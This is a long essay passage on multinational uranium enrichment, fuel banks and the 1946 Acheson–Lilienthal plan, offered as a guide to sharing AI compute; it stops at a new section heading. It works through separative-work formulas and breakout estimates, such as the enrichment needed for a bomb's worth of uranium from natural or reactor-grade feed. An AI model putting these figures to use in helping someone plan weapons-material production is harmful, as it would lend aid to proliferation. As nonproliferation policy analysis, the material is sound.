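# Multinational uranium enrichment and fuel banks, and what they predict for shared AI compute

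## Enrichment, latency and the forms a shared arrangement can take

Uranium enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most nuclear power stations need enriched uranium as fuel, but further enrichment produces material for nuclear weapons. To limit the number of countries with their own enrichment plants, governments have repeatedly proposed since 1946 that several states own plants together, or that states without a plant get a guarantee of fuel. Some of these proposals produced working institutions, including the British, Dutch and German company URENCO and a fuel reserve in Kazakhstan owned by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civil nuclear sites. Others, including the most ambitious, failed. Writers on artificial intelligence now look to this history as a guide to how states might share compute, the specialised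 chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI models.

### Why a fuel plant can make bomb material

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope whose fission releases most of the energy in a reactor or a uranium bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a weapon typically uses about 90%. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant must separate them by mass, which differs by a little over 1%.

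*Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains how commercial plants enrich uranium with centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into tall, thin rotors that spin in a vacuum at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions a minute. Molecules with the heavier isotope drift towards the wall, and those with the lighter one gather near the centre, where the plant draws them off. One centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers run many in parallel as a stage and link 10 to 20 stages into a cascade. Each stage sends its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back. Enriched uranium leaves at one end of the cascade and depleted uranium, called tails, leaves at the other.

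A cascade laid out for reactor fuel does not reach 90% enrichment in normal running. Its owner would have to feed the product through again or rearrange the pipes, and *Approaches to Reducing Proliferation Risk in the Civilian Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (Saltiel, 2007) notes that centrifuges are easy to reconfigure. Most of the enrichment work is done by the time a plant has made reactor fuel. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, 4% fuel has 24, and weapons material has one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Making reactor fuel therefore removes more than four-fifths of the unwanted isotope. The last steps also handle very little material, since a tonne of natural uranium gives 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade metal.

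The industry measures this work in separative work units (SWU). The amount needed depends on how much uranium goes in, how far the plant enriches it and how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. Making one kilogram of 5% fuel takes 7.9 SWU if the tails contain 0.25% uranium-235. Lowering that to 0.20% raises the work to 8.9 SWU but saves a kilogram of natural uranium. A plant's capacity is the number of SWU it can deliver in a year. Fuelling a large reactor for a year takes about 140,000 SWU, whereas making one bomb's worth of material from natural uranium takes only 5,000 to 6,000 SWU by the standard formula.

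The legal threshold between low-enriched uranium (LEU) and highly enriched uranium (HEU) is 20%, and the IAEA's safeguards glossary counts uranium at exactly 20% as HEU. The agency classes HEU as "direct use" material, meaning that it can be made into a bomb without further enrichment. Its benchmark amount for one bomb, called the significant quantity, is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in HEU. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon: 7 to 10 days from HEU metal, one to three weeks from HEU oxide, and three to twelve months from LEU. These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested all the other facilities it needs, so they are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

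Latency is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make one with the plants, material and skills it already has. Breakout time is the time from a decision to make a weapon to having enough material for one. More centrifuges shorten breakout time, and so does a stock of partly enriched uranium. Latency is broader and harder to measure because it includes what engineers know. A state that can build centrifuges keeps that ability even if its only declared plant closes, and it could build a second plant where inspectors do not look. Such a plant would be hard to detect because modern centrifuges use little electricity, about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, compared with about 2,500 for gaseous diffusion, the older method used in the large Cold War plants.

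### The treaty bargain and its disputed clause

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, bars the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from helping others to get one. All other members promise under Articles II and III never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection. In exchange, Article VI commits every member, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and Article IV protects an "inalienable right" to "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and obliges members to help one another exercise it. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

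Article IV does not use the word "enrichment", and governments disagree about whether the right includes it. Most IAEA member states think it does, according to *Can Commercial-Scale Uranium Enrichment Plants be Safeguarded?* (Goldston, 2025). Iran reads the article as covering every step of fuel production, and the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA thought this reading was perhaps not legally wrong, in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the ‘Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy’ Dilemma?*. The United States rejects Iran's reading. Its representative Christopher Yeaw told the treaty's 2026 Review Conference that no inalienable right to enrich exists, Energy Central reported. John Kerry, then secretary of state, had already called the treaty silent on the matter in August 2015, according to National Review's *There Is No International-Law ‘Right’ to Enrich Uranium*.

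The American case rests on the treaty's text and its negotiating history. Under the text, members hold the right only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so a state that is working towards a weapon forfeits it. On the history, NPEC, a Washington policy centre, notes in its commentary *Should we walk away from the NPT or double down* that some states proposed an amendment guaranteeing the entire fuel cycle and that the negotiators rejected it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rejecting a guarantee left the treaty silent and did not create a ban. An expert group convened by the IAEA, with members from 26 states, reached the opposite conclusion from the American one in *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005). It held that the drafters worded Article IV to prevent this kind of later narrowing, and that no legal barrier stops a member in good standing from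 running the whole fuel cycle by itself.

Practice also supports the broad reading. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and all have enrichment plants. NPEC regards Washington's acceptance of the Japanese and European plants as a failure of nerve, but does not dispute that Washington accepted them. The most defensible position is probably that the treaty contains no explicit right to enrich and no rule against it. If a joint scheme required states to renounce enrichment, most of them would therefore be giving up a right they believe they already have.

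### What safeguards detect

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, place seals and cameras, and take environmental samples. They look for missing declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared sites. Safeguards are meant to make early detection likely enough to deter governments. The IAEA does not promise certainty, and Goldston considers it very difficult to verify that enrichment is exclusively peaceful.

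Even perfect inspection would not remove a state's ability to enrich uranium. A plant that has passed every check for twenty years can keep enriching after its government gives notice and sends the inspectors home. Inspection also depends on the host's continuing consent. The United States told the 2026 Review Conference that Iran had, for nearly a year, denied the IAEA critical access to its highly enriched uranium and information about it. Safeguards provide warning, and the value of that warning depends on breakout time, which is how long a state needs to produce a bomb's worth of material. If breakout takes less time than other governments need to agree on a response, the warning does little to help them prevent it. Shared ownership and fuel guarantees are supposed to fill this gap.

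### Four forms of sharing

The least ambitious form is a guarantee of fuel. A state keeps buying from its usual supplier, and other suppliers, a group of governments or the IAEA promise to replace the supply if that supplier cuts the state off for political reasons. The guarantee can also take the form of a fuel bank, a store of LEU set aside for such a case. Neither arrangement gives the state a share in an enrichment plant. Some proposals require a state to renounce national enrichment to qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2012) records that the United States attached such a condition to its Global Nuclear Energy Partnership in 2006 and dropped it in 2007. Without the condition, a guarantee removes no enrichment capacity and can only weaken one motive for building a plant, the fear of a cut-off.

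A state can also buy shares in a plant abroad, which entitle it to part of the output but give it no access to the centrifuge technology. This is usually called a black-box arrangement. Shareholders learn nothing that would help them build a bomb, so their latency does not rise. Russia opened a centre of this kind at Angarsk in Siberia in 2007. The older model is Eurodif, a French plant with Italian, Spanish, Belgian and Iranian co-owners, which used gaseous diffusion and kept that technology equally closed. Russia and France already had nuclear weapons, so the danger of a host seizing the plant mattered little. The host can also be the party without access to the technology, as with the URENCO plant in New Mexico, which the United States regulates but does not manage.

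That danger is real when states without weapons run a plant jointly and share the technology. URENCO is the standard example. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands pooled their centrifuge work, put plants in all three countries and set a joint committee of governments over the company. The advantage is that a host that wanted to misuse its plant would first have to deceive or expel its partners' staff. The IAEA expert group thought that such an arrangement, with tight control of technology and personnel, could make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult. But every partner also gains knowledge that can leak. URENCO has since become more guarded, and the World Nuclear Association describes its technology as closed to both host countries and other shareholders.

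International ownership of all enrichment plants is the most far-reaching form, and the United States proposed it in 1946. An international authority would carry out every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to enrichment, and leave the safe ones to states. Any national enrichment plant would then be illegal, so inspectors would only have to find it, not judge its purpose. The expert group of 2005 concluded that such a binding rule would change the bargain of the treaty. It expected states without nuclear weapons to agree only if the rule applied to everyone and the nuclear powers had taken further steps towards disarmament.

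### Who enriches uranium today

Any new arrangement would enter a market that four companies dominate. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the capacity of every significant plant in 2025, and its figures add up to about 65.5 million SWU a year.

| Operator | Location of plants | Capacity (million SWU a year) | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosatom | Russia | 29.0 | 44% |
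| URENCO | Germany, Netherlands, UK, US | 17.5 | 27% |
| CNNC | China | about 11 | 17% |
| Orano | France | 7.5 | 11% |
| All others | Eight countries | about 0.3 | under 1% |

These are shares of capacity. Shares of sales differ because CNNC mainly supplies Chinese reactors. Rosatom and CNNC are state companies. URENCO is owned in equal thirds by the British government, the Dutch government and two German utilities (World Nuclear News, *Urenco reports order book at record levels*), so a multinational consortium already holds over a quarter of the world's capacity. Nuclear News' *Panelists talk domestic enrichment expansion at Global 2026* (2026) puts the United States' share of global enrichment at 64% in 1985 and less than 1% in 2024, though these figures evidently leave out the URENCO plant in New Mexico.

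Most of the growth is going to the same companies. Zhang (2026) used satellite images to identify three more large Chinese plants, at Lanzhou, Hanzhong and Emeishan, that could start up from late 2026. Zhang estimates their capacity at 1.5 to 2 million SWU a year each, which would bring China's total to around 16 million, close to URENCO's present capacity. Orano is enlarging its French plant to 10 million SWU a year and plans another of 7.4 million in Tennessee, according to IPFM's *Plans to expand the enrichment capacity* (2026), a survey by an international panel of experts on weapons materials. URENCO plans to expand its American site to 7.1 million by 2036.

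This market has worked well for ordinary customers. The IAEA expert group cited a Finnish power station that, within two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. Such a buyer has little use for a fuel bank, but a government that expects sanctions, or has already suffered them, may not trust the four sellers and their parent states to keep supplying it.

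An enrichment plant's commercial importance is also a poor guide to its weapons risk. Brazil's plant at Resende has a capacity of 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, too little to fuel one large reactor. Pakistan's military plant at Kahuta has even less, 30,000 to 45,000 SWU, but can produce enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year. A consortium or fuel bank could therefore supply almost every reactor in the world and still not cover the few small plants that matter most for weapons.

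The IAEA expert group judged each arrangement by its effect on non-proliferation and on security of supply, and found few ways in the historical record to satisfy both. Judging the schemes proposed since 1946 requires evidence on two questions. The first is whether the scheme lowers latency, so that a state that later decides to build a weapon would need longer or run a greater risk of discovery. The second is whether states will accept it, including those whose plants cause the concern.

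## The design argument of 1946: the Acheson–Lilienthal plan and its defeat

In early 1946, five American consultants spent seven weeks writing a proposal to put every enrichment plant under international ownership. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. The United Nations had just created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls, and Secretary of State James Byrnes needed an American position to present there. He gave the task to a committee led by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson, which passed the technical work to the board of consultants. The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development corporation. The other members were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, and executives from Monsanto, General Electric and a telephone company.

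Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They presented it as a starting point and left much of the detail to negotiation, but explained their reasoning at length.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system for a treaty that would let every country develop atomic energy but ban bombs. They concluded unanimously that such a treaty could not provide security while governments, or companies under their control, ran the plants.

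The difficulty was partly technical. Peaceful and military programmes follow the same path for much of the way, and no single checkpoint was reliable enough, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onwards and judge what each operator intended. A gaseous diffusion plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to keep track of individual scientists as well as meters and accounts. They would also need to know as much as the operators, because they could not search intelligently for a kind of factory they did not know existed.

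The consultants gave more weight to the human difficulties. They thought able scientists would not want to spend their careers looking for evidence of other people's bad faith, and large numbers of foreign inspectors would cause resentment, in the United States as much as anywhere. Rivalry would also undermine the system from the start, because a government that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

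This forecast was probably too pessimistic. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors monitor nationally controlled plants, the arrangement the consultants rejected, and most governments have accepted it for decades. But the consultants were right that inspection leaves the plant under the government's control.

### What the Authority would own

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous activities away from governments altogether. They thought this feasible because those activities all depended on uranium. No other natural material can sustain a chain reaction, thorium is useful only in combination with uranium, and rich ores of both seemed to occur only under special geological conditions. Control could therefore begin at a limited number of mines.

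The consultants defined an activity as dangerous if it solved, either as built or after minor alteration, one of the three main problems of bomb-making: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning that material into a weapon. The dangerous list included uranium mining and refining, enrichment by any known method, plutonium production, and research on atomic explosives. The safe list included radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which was deliberately made hard to use in a bomb. The consultants considered these power reactors a marginal case that needed some supervision.

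A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would carry out everything on the dangerous list. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and conduct the weapons research. Governments and companies could do the rest under licence, using denatured material that the Authority owned and leased to them. The dangerous reactors that made fuel for the safe ones would generate about as much power as the safe ones did, so the Authority would produce about half of all atomic power.

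The consultants wanted the Authority to do research and run plants partly so that it would attract good scientists and stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it. Its engineers would inspect licensed reactors while advising the operators. If the Authority suspected secret work at a site it had no right to enter, it could present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government concerned to grant access.

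### The "red light"

Once the Authority held a monopoly, inspectors would no longer need to determine what a national plant was for. A government that opened a uranium mine or built an enrichment plant would break the treaty by doing so, whatever purpose it claimed. The consultants called this a "red light", and other governments could act on it without waiting for proof of misuse. Interference with one of the Authority's plants would be an equally clear signal.

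This rule settles how to interpret a national plant once it is found, but someone still has to find it. The consultants thought that would be easy, because the effort from mine to bomb was so vast that no government could hide it. They had in mind the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They thought enrichment would probably always require such plants, but warned that this was not a law of nature. Small centrifuge plants that use little power have since confirmed the warning. Mines also became harder to watch. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, points out that prospectors later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it in 1946. The legal half of the argument has therefore held up much better than the claim about detection.

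### Seizure and the "strategic balance"

The consultants admitted that the Authority could not defend its plants by force. A United Nations guard might be desirable, but it would be little more than a token against a host state's army. Instead, they proposed that the Authority's charter include a plan to spread the plants and stockpiles across several countries. If one host seized the facilities on its territory, other countries would have similar ones on theirs and need not fall behind. The consultants called this a "strategic balance". They also wanted to keep stocks of bomb-usable material as small as was economic, and to store material in denatured or dilute form where possible. URENCO's members later spread their plants among themselves similarly.

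The balance would have equalised latency among the hosts without eliminating it. The United States would have gone from having bombs to having only the means to make them, and other hosts would have received their first enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. Knowledge would also have spread, because the Authority was to recruit internationally and the consultants wanted no secrets about atomic energy to remain once the plan was fully operating. A country without one of the Authority's plants would have had to rely on the hosts to restrain one another.

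Estimates differed on how much warning a seizure would give. According to Wu, the consultants estimated that a state that took over the Authority's production plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. One of them imagined a dictator whose soldiers throw out the international staff and seize the local plant. The other members respond with a conventional war and attack the plant first, well before a bomb is ready. Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice to negotiate for the United States, put the warning at three months to a year and expected technical progress to shorten it. Wu could not establish the source of Baruch's estimate.

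The consultants estimated a longer delay for the licensed power reactors. To divert the fuel, a government would have to shut down the reactor, remove the radioactive waste products, separate out the denaturant and build plants for making weapons. Barnard and colleagues thought two or three years might pass before the government had a small number of bombs.

That estimate depended heavily on denaturing, and the government soon had to correct the public's impression of the method. Twelve scientists from the wartime bomb project explained it in a press release of 9 April, the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Two of them, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had also served on Lilienthal's board. Denaturing means adding another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot remove. For uranium-235 the obvious choice is uranium-238, and the result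 is what the industry now calls low-enriched uranium. Reversing the process takes a separation plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. The scientists thought a government would probably need one to three years to build such a plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If the plant already existed, it would take months. Without reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, they wrote, it would be unwise to count on even a year.

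So the two-to-three-year estimate holds only for a country with no enrichment plant, secret or otherwise. It would not have held for the hosts, because the strategic balance required the Authority to put enrichment plants on their territory. A host that seized its plant and its leased fuel would have had both the material and the means to enrich it. For such a country, the scientists' "some months" is a better estimate than the original plan's.

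In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call denaturing technically impossible. This is fair for plutonium but too strong for uranium, because a state can't use diluted uranium directly in a bomb, even though re-enriching it takes much less work than enriching natural uranium.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. The plan he presented to the UN commission on 14 June 1946 differed from the consultants' version in several ways.

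Baruch's best-known addition was certain and immediate punishment for specified violations, such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. The consultants had designed a warning system and left the response to governments. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed sanctions, apparently because they thought them politically unworkable. Baruch also wanted to prevent any permanent member of the Security Council from using its veto to protect a violator. This was awkward for the United States, which had insisted on a veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter because it would not let others order American troops into action.

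Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace all thought removing the veto would make little practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council.

A less famous change did more damage to the plan's logic. Mining companies had lobbied Baruch against international ownership, and Fred Searls, a mining engineer in his delegation, doubted that the Authority could manage every source of uranium. Baruch therefore offered the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that left room for national and private mining under its control. The Authority would still have owned the uranium once it was mined, and a national enrichment plant would still have been a violation in itself. But if some national mines were legal, the existence of a mine would no longer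 be a violation, and inspectors would again have to check whether licensed operators were diverting ore.

### The Soviet reply and the order of concessions

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later. He proposed that governments first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Only the United States had any. Each government would punish violations under its own laws. A committee would meanwhile study how to ensure compliance, and the Security Council veto would remain.

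The two proposals would have exposed different countries to risk:

| Stage | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early | The Authority surveys and takes control of uranium in all countries | The United States stops making bombs and destroys those it has |
| Later | The Authority takes over plants, and the United States releases know-how as each task requires it | Governments agree on a system of control |
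| End | The United States has given up its bombs, at a date left to negotiation | Inspectors check compliance |
| Main loser if the process stops early | The Soviet Union, which has revealed its resources | The United States, which has disarmed without assurance about others |

The consultants had been reluctant to write about stages because they feared that a timetable would imply distrust of the Soviet Union, but Acheson's committee insisted that they do so. Vannevar Bush, a member of the committee, argued that the United States had sent most of its army home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large forces. The consultants' final text assured American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition. The same assurance gave Moscow reason to be suspicious. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union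 had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

American officials were also taking a risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information other governments needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a well-equipped country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

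Neither side changed its position much. The Soviet Union later accepted periodic inspection of declared plants but rejected inspectors stationed permanently in the country, and its proposals contained almost nothing on undeclared sites. The United States never specified the conditions under which it would give up its bombs. In 1947 the Soviet side suggested that the control body might make some decisions by majority vote, and Wu cites one historian's view that the American side missed an opportunity by not exploring what this meant.

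At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The vote is weak evidence of support. Most of the ten had no realistic prospect of building a bomb soon and so had little to give up, while the plan could not work without Soviet territory and consent. In 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed approval of the commission's reports in the Security Council. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the talks ended in November.

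### Why it failed

The Soviet Union would probably have rejected the Acheson–Lilienthal plan even without Baruch's changes. The quarrel over the veto took up much of the negotiation and gave the Soviet delegates a respectable ground for refusing, but they also objected to central parts of the original plan. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the Authority interfere in a country's internal affairs, and he told the commission in July 1946 that the proposed inspections were incompatible with state sovereignty. The consultants' own version had already included full international ownership and foreign staff.

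Wu puts more weight on how Washington prepared. The scientists who designed the controls disclaimed responsibility for the politics, and the diplomats then treated the scientists' requirements as non-negotiable. Very few people asked what the Soviet Union could accept. American officials also thought they had time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need about 20 years to build a bomb, while Bush and the chemist James Conant guessed three or four. Groves's estimate, which proved badly wrong, made compromise look unnecessary.

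Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the episode for lessons about controlling AI and other powerful technologies, conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that there were several obstacles and removing one would not have been enough. Any sequence of steps favoured one side. Monitoring strict enough to reassure Washington would have revealed where Soviet facilities were and how weak the country was after the war, and Moscow would have seen that exposure as a threat to its survival. Support in Washington was shallow, and Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure others could not arm. Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

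The evidence about Stalin is the strongest reason to doubt that better drafting could have saved the plan, since no choice of clauses would have changed his decision. But Gromyko's remark is a late recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have done relatively little work on the Soviet side. The broader claim that the plan's failure was overdetermined is plausible but hard to test on one case, because the obstacles were all present together and reinforced one another. American officials delayed disarmament because they distrusted Stalin, and the delay gave Stalin further reason to distrust them.

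Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. Their examples include Stalin's death in late 1945, fewer conflicts of interest in Europe and Asia, and rough equality in conventional and nuclear strength. Equality is the most relevant to the plan's design. The strategic balance would have created it at the end of the process, but negotiations began with an American monopoly, and nobody found a way to move from monopoly to equality that both governments considered safe.

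### Evidence from a plan nobody tried

Governments never set up the Authority, so nobody knows whether its staff would have put the organisation before their own countries, whether it would have found a hidden plant, or whether the strategic balance would have deterred a host country from seizing the Authority's plants. We therefore cannot conclude from the plan's defeat that joint ownership is unworkable, or from the later arms race that the Authority would have prevented it.

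The Soviet refusal is evidence about whether states will accept international control, but it comes from an extreme case. A great power had to choose between its own bomb programme and a scheme under which its main rival would disarm last. Its refusal is a poor guide to how a small country with one nuclear power station would respond to a guarantee of fuel.

The 1946 design was never tried, so proposals that apply it to AI compute rest on its argument about ownership without any operating record. That argument can still be judged by logic. Banning national enrichment removes the need to prove intent, but only if the ban covers every country. If even a few governments keep their own plants, inspectors in those countries must again determine what each plant is for.

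## How much each arrangement lengthens the road to a weapon

Part of the delay that an arrangement imposes can be calculated. The same formula gives the enrichment work needed for a year of reactor fuel and for a bomb, and it can convert a plant's capacity into bombs' worth of material per year. The formula covers only the material, so the time a government would need to build a plant or design a weapon has to be estimated in other ways.

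### The separative-work formula

An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams, the product and the tails. Let F, P and W be the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the tails, and let f, p and w be the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Everything that goes in must come out, so

F = P + W and F·f = P·p + W·w

Together these give the feed needed for a chosen product:

F = P·(p − w) / (f − w)

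The separative work S is then

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is the value function, x stands for any of the three fractions, and ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either one. S is the value of the two streams leaving the plant minus the value of the feed. V has no unit, so S is in kilograms, and one kilogram of separative work is one SWU. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that the measure is useful because, in an ideal cascade, S is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and so to the energy and capital the job requires.

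Natural uranium feed (f = 0.00711) and tails of 0.3% (w = 0.003) give V(f) = 4.869 and V(w) = 5.771. For weapons uranium at 90% enrichment (p = 0.90), V(p) is 1.758. To produce one kilogram of it, a plant needs 0.897 / 0.00411 = 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The separative work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or 193 SWU. The same calculation for reactor fuel at 4.5% gives 6.23 SWU per kilogram. A significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment.

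| | One significant quantity | A year's fuel for a 1,000-megawatt reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 kg at 90% | 20,000 kg at 4.5% |
| Natural uranium needed | 6.1 tonnes | 204 tonnes |
| SWU per kilogram of product | 193 | 6.23 |
| Total SWU | about 5,400 | about 125,000 |

Fueling the reactor takes 23 times as much enrichment work as producing the uranium for the bomb. A kilogram of weapons uranium takes 31 times as much work as a kilogram of fuel, but the reactor uses 720 times as many kilograms. The World Nuclear Association gives a higher figure for a reactor, 140,000 SWU, probably because it assumes a lower tails level. At 0.25% tails, the formula gives about 137,000 SWU for the same 20 tonnes.

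The 25 kg figure is the less certain number. The IAEA defines it as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", allowing for losses in processing, and uses it to decide how often to inspect. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that it is neither the minimum for a bomb nor an estimate of what a typical bomb contains. Some critics think it is much too high. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC) repeats a proposal by analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the values for plutonium and HEU by a factor of about eight. If they are right, one bomb takes roughly 700 SWU, and all the counts of significant quantities given below are too low.

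### Why a small plant is enough

A plant delivering 5,400 SWU a year could produce one significant quantity annually, but it would meet only about 4% of one reactor's needs, so no utility would build it for fuel. Brazil's plant at Resende, at 50,000 to 60,000 SWU a year, is equivalent to 9 to 11 significant quantities annually. The IAEA expert group of 2005 thought that most industrialised countries could build a small centrifuge plant if cost did not matter, and that the machines needed for one significant quantity would fit in a good-sized conference room.

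A stock of reactor fuel shortens the work further, because part of the enrichment needed for a weapon is already done. The expert group put that share at six-tenths for uranium enriched to 3.5% and nine-tenths at 20%. The formula gives 63% and 90%, and 69% for fuel at 4.5%. Starting from 4.5% fuel, a significant quantity takes about 1,700 SWU instead of 5,400, which the small plant could do in under four months. The operators would first have to adapt the plant, which would add to that time.

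A national enrichment plant too small to produce a bomb's worth of material each year would also be useless as a source of fuel. Joint schemes therefore have to change who holds the plant or where it stands, rather than rely on limiting its size.

### A joint plant on a member's soil

URENCO's plant at Gronau, Germany, is the clearest case of a large joint plant in a country without nuclear weapons. The IPFM put its capacity at 3,400 tonnes SWU (3.4 million SWU) a year in June 2026. URENCO's web page *Enrichment services and fuel cycle products* gives a slightly higher figure of 3,500, and another IPFM note, *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans*, gives 3,600 for January 2025. URENCO is adding machines that should bring the plant to about 3,700 in 2026 or 2027.

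Gronau's capacity of 3.4 million SWU could fuel 27 reactors of the kind in the table. Starting from natural uranium, that capacity is equivalent to about 630 significant quantities a year, or 17.6 tonnes of weapons uranium. *The road to the bomb (II)*, an article on the German debate about nuclear weapons, gives a similar figure, around 17 tonnes, for the plant's approved capacity. The expansion under way would add more than 50 significant quantities a year, about five times the figure for the whole Resende plant.

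In theory, Gronau could do the enrichment work for one bomb in 14 hours. No host could achieve this, because the plant makes reactor fuel and its new managers would have to adapt it. The expert group thought that operators of an established plant, free of outside restraint, might need as little as a few months to produce a first significant quantity. At Gronau's scale, more capacity hardly shortens that time. It does let a host produce several bombs' worth with a small part of the plant, since 1% of Gronau's capacity is equivalent to six significant quantities a year.

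Joint ownership of Gronau has left Germany with as much enrichment capacity as a bomb programme could use, so material would not be its main obstacle. OSW (2026), a Warsaw research centre, reports that analysts class Germany as a "threshold state", able to acquire weapons within a few years if it had the political will, a great deal of money and favourable international conditions. A German nuclear expert quoted in *The road to the bomb (II)* says it could do so within three years. Most of that time would have to go on work other than enrichment, such as designing and building the weapon.

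### Ninety tonnes of fuel in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan holds low enriched uranium but no enrichment machines. Sources usually give its size as 90 tonnes, but they disagree about what that weight refers to. The IAEA's web page on the bank describes 90 tonnes of "low enriched uranium hexafluoride", the compound that enrichment plants process. About two-thirds of that compound's weight is uranium, so on this reading the bank would hold 61 tonnes of uranium.

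The bank's 90 tonnes are almost certainly the weight of the uranium alone, contained in roughly 133 tonnes of hexafluoride. The IAEA's agreement with the host, *Accord entre l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique et le gouvernement* (2017), defines the bank as up to 60 full cylinders of a standard type called 30B. According to the World Nuclear Association, each holds 2.27 tonnes of hexafluoride, containing 1.54 tonnes of uranium, so 60 would hold about 136 tonnes of hexafluoride, including 92 tonnes of uranium. *The Journeys of the Two Shipments of Low-Enriched Uranium* (2020), the IAEA's account of the deliveries, lists 48 tonnes in 32 cylinders and 42 tonnes in 28. That is exactly 1.5 tonnes per cylinder, close to the uranium content of a full one. Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an IAEA article, equates the stock with one full core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor or three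 reloads.

The host agreement caps enrichment at a nominal 4.95%. If all the uranium in the bank is at that level, about 640,000 SWU of enrichment work has already been done. A state with centrifuges could turn it into almost 170 significant quantities with about 260,000 SWU more, whereas producing the same amount from natural uranium would take 900,000 SWU.

Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it could not enrich the fuel bank's LEU any further. A government that seized the cylinders would have about 70% of the separative work for a weapon already done, but it would still have to obtain centrifuges, learn to run them and keep them hidden or defended, after a seizure that the IAEA could hardly miss. The agreement adds a legal barrier by making the LEU the agency's property and immune from confiscation, but the physical barrier is the lack of an enrichment plant.

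The same stock would be dangerous in a country that already had centrifuges. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, objects to leaving Iran with a stock diluted to 3 to 5% because Iran could enrich it again relatively quickly. It worries even about natural uranium that has already been converted to hexafluoride, since Iran currently lacks working plants to make that compound. A fuel bank is safest in countries with the least enrichment capacity.

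### What stays with a state after a rupture

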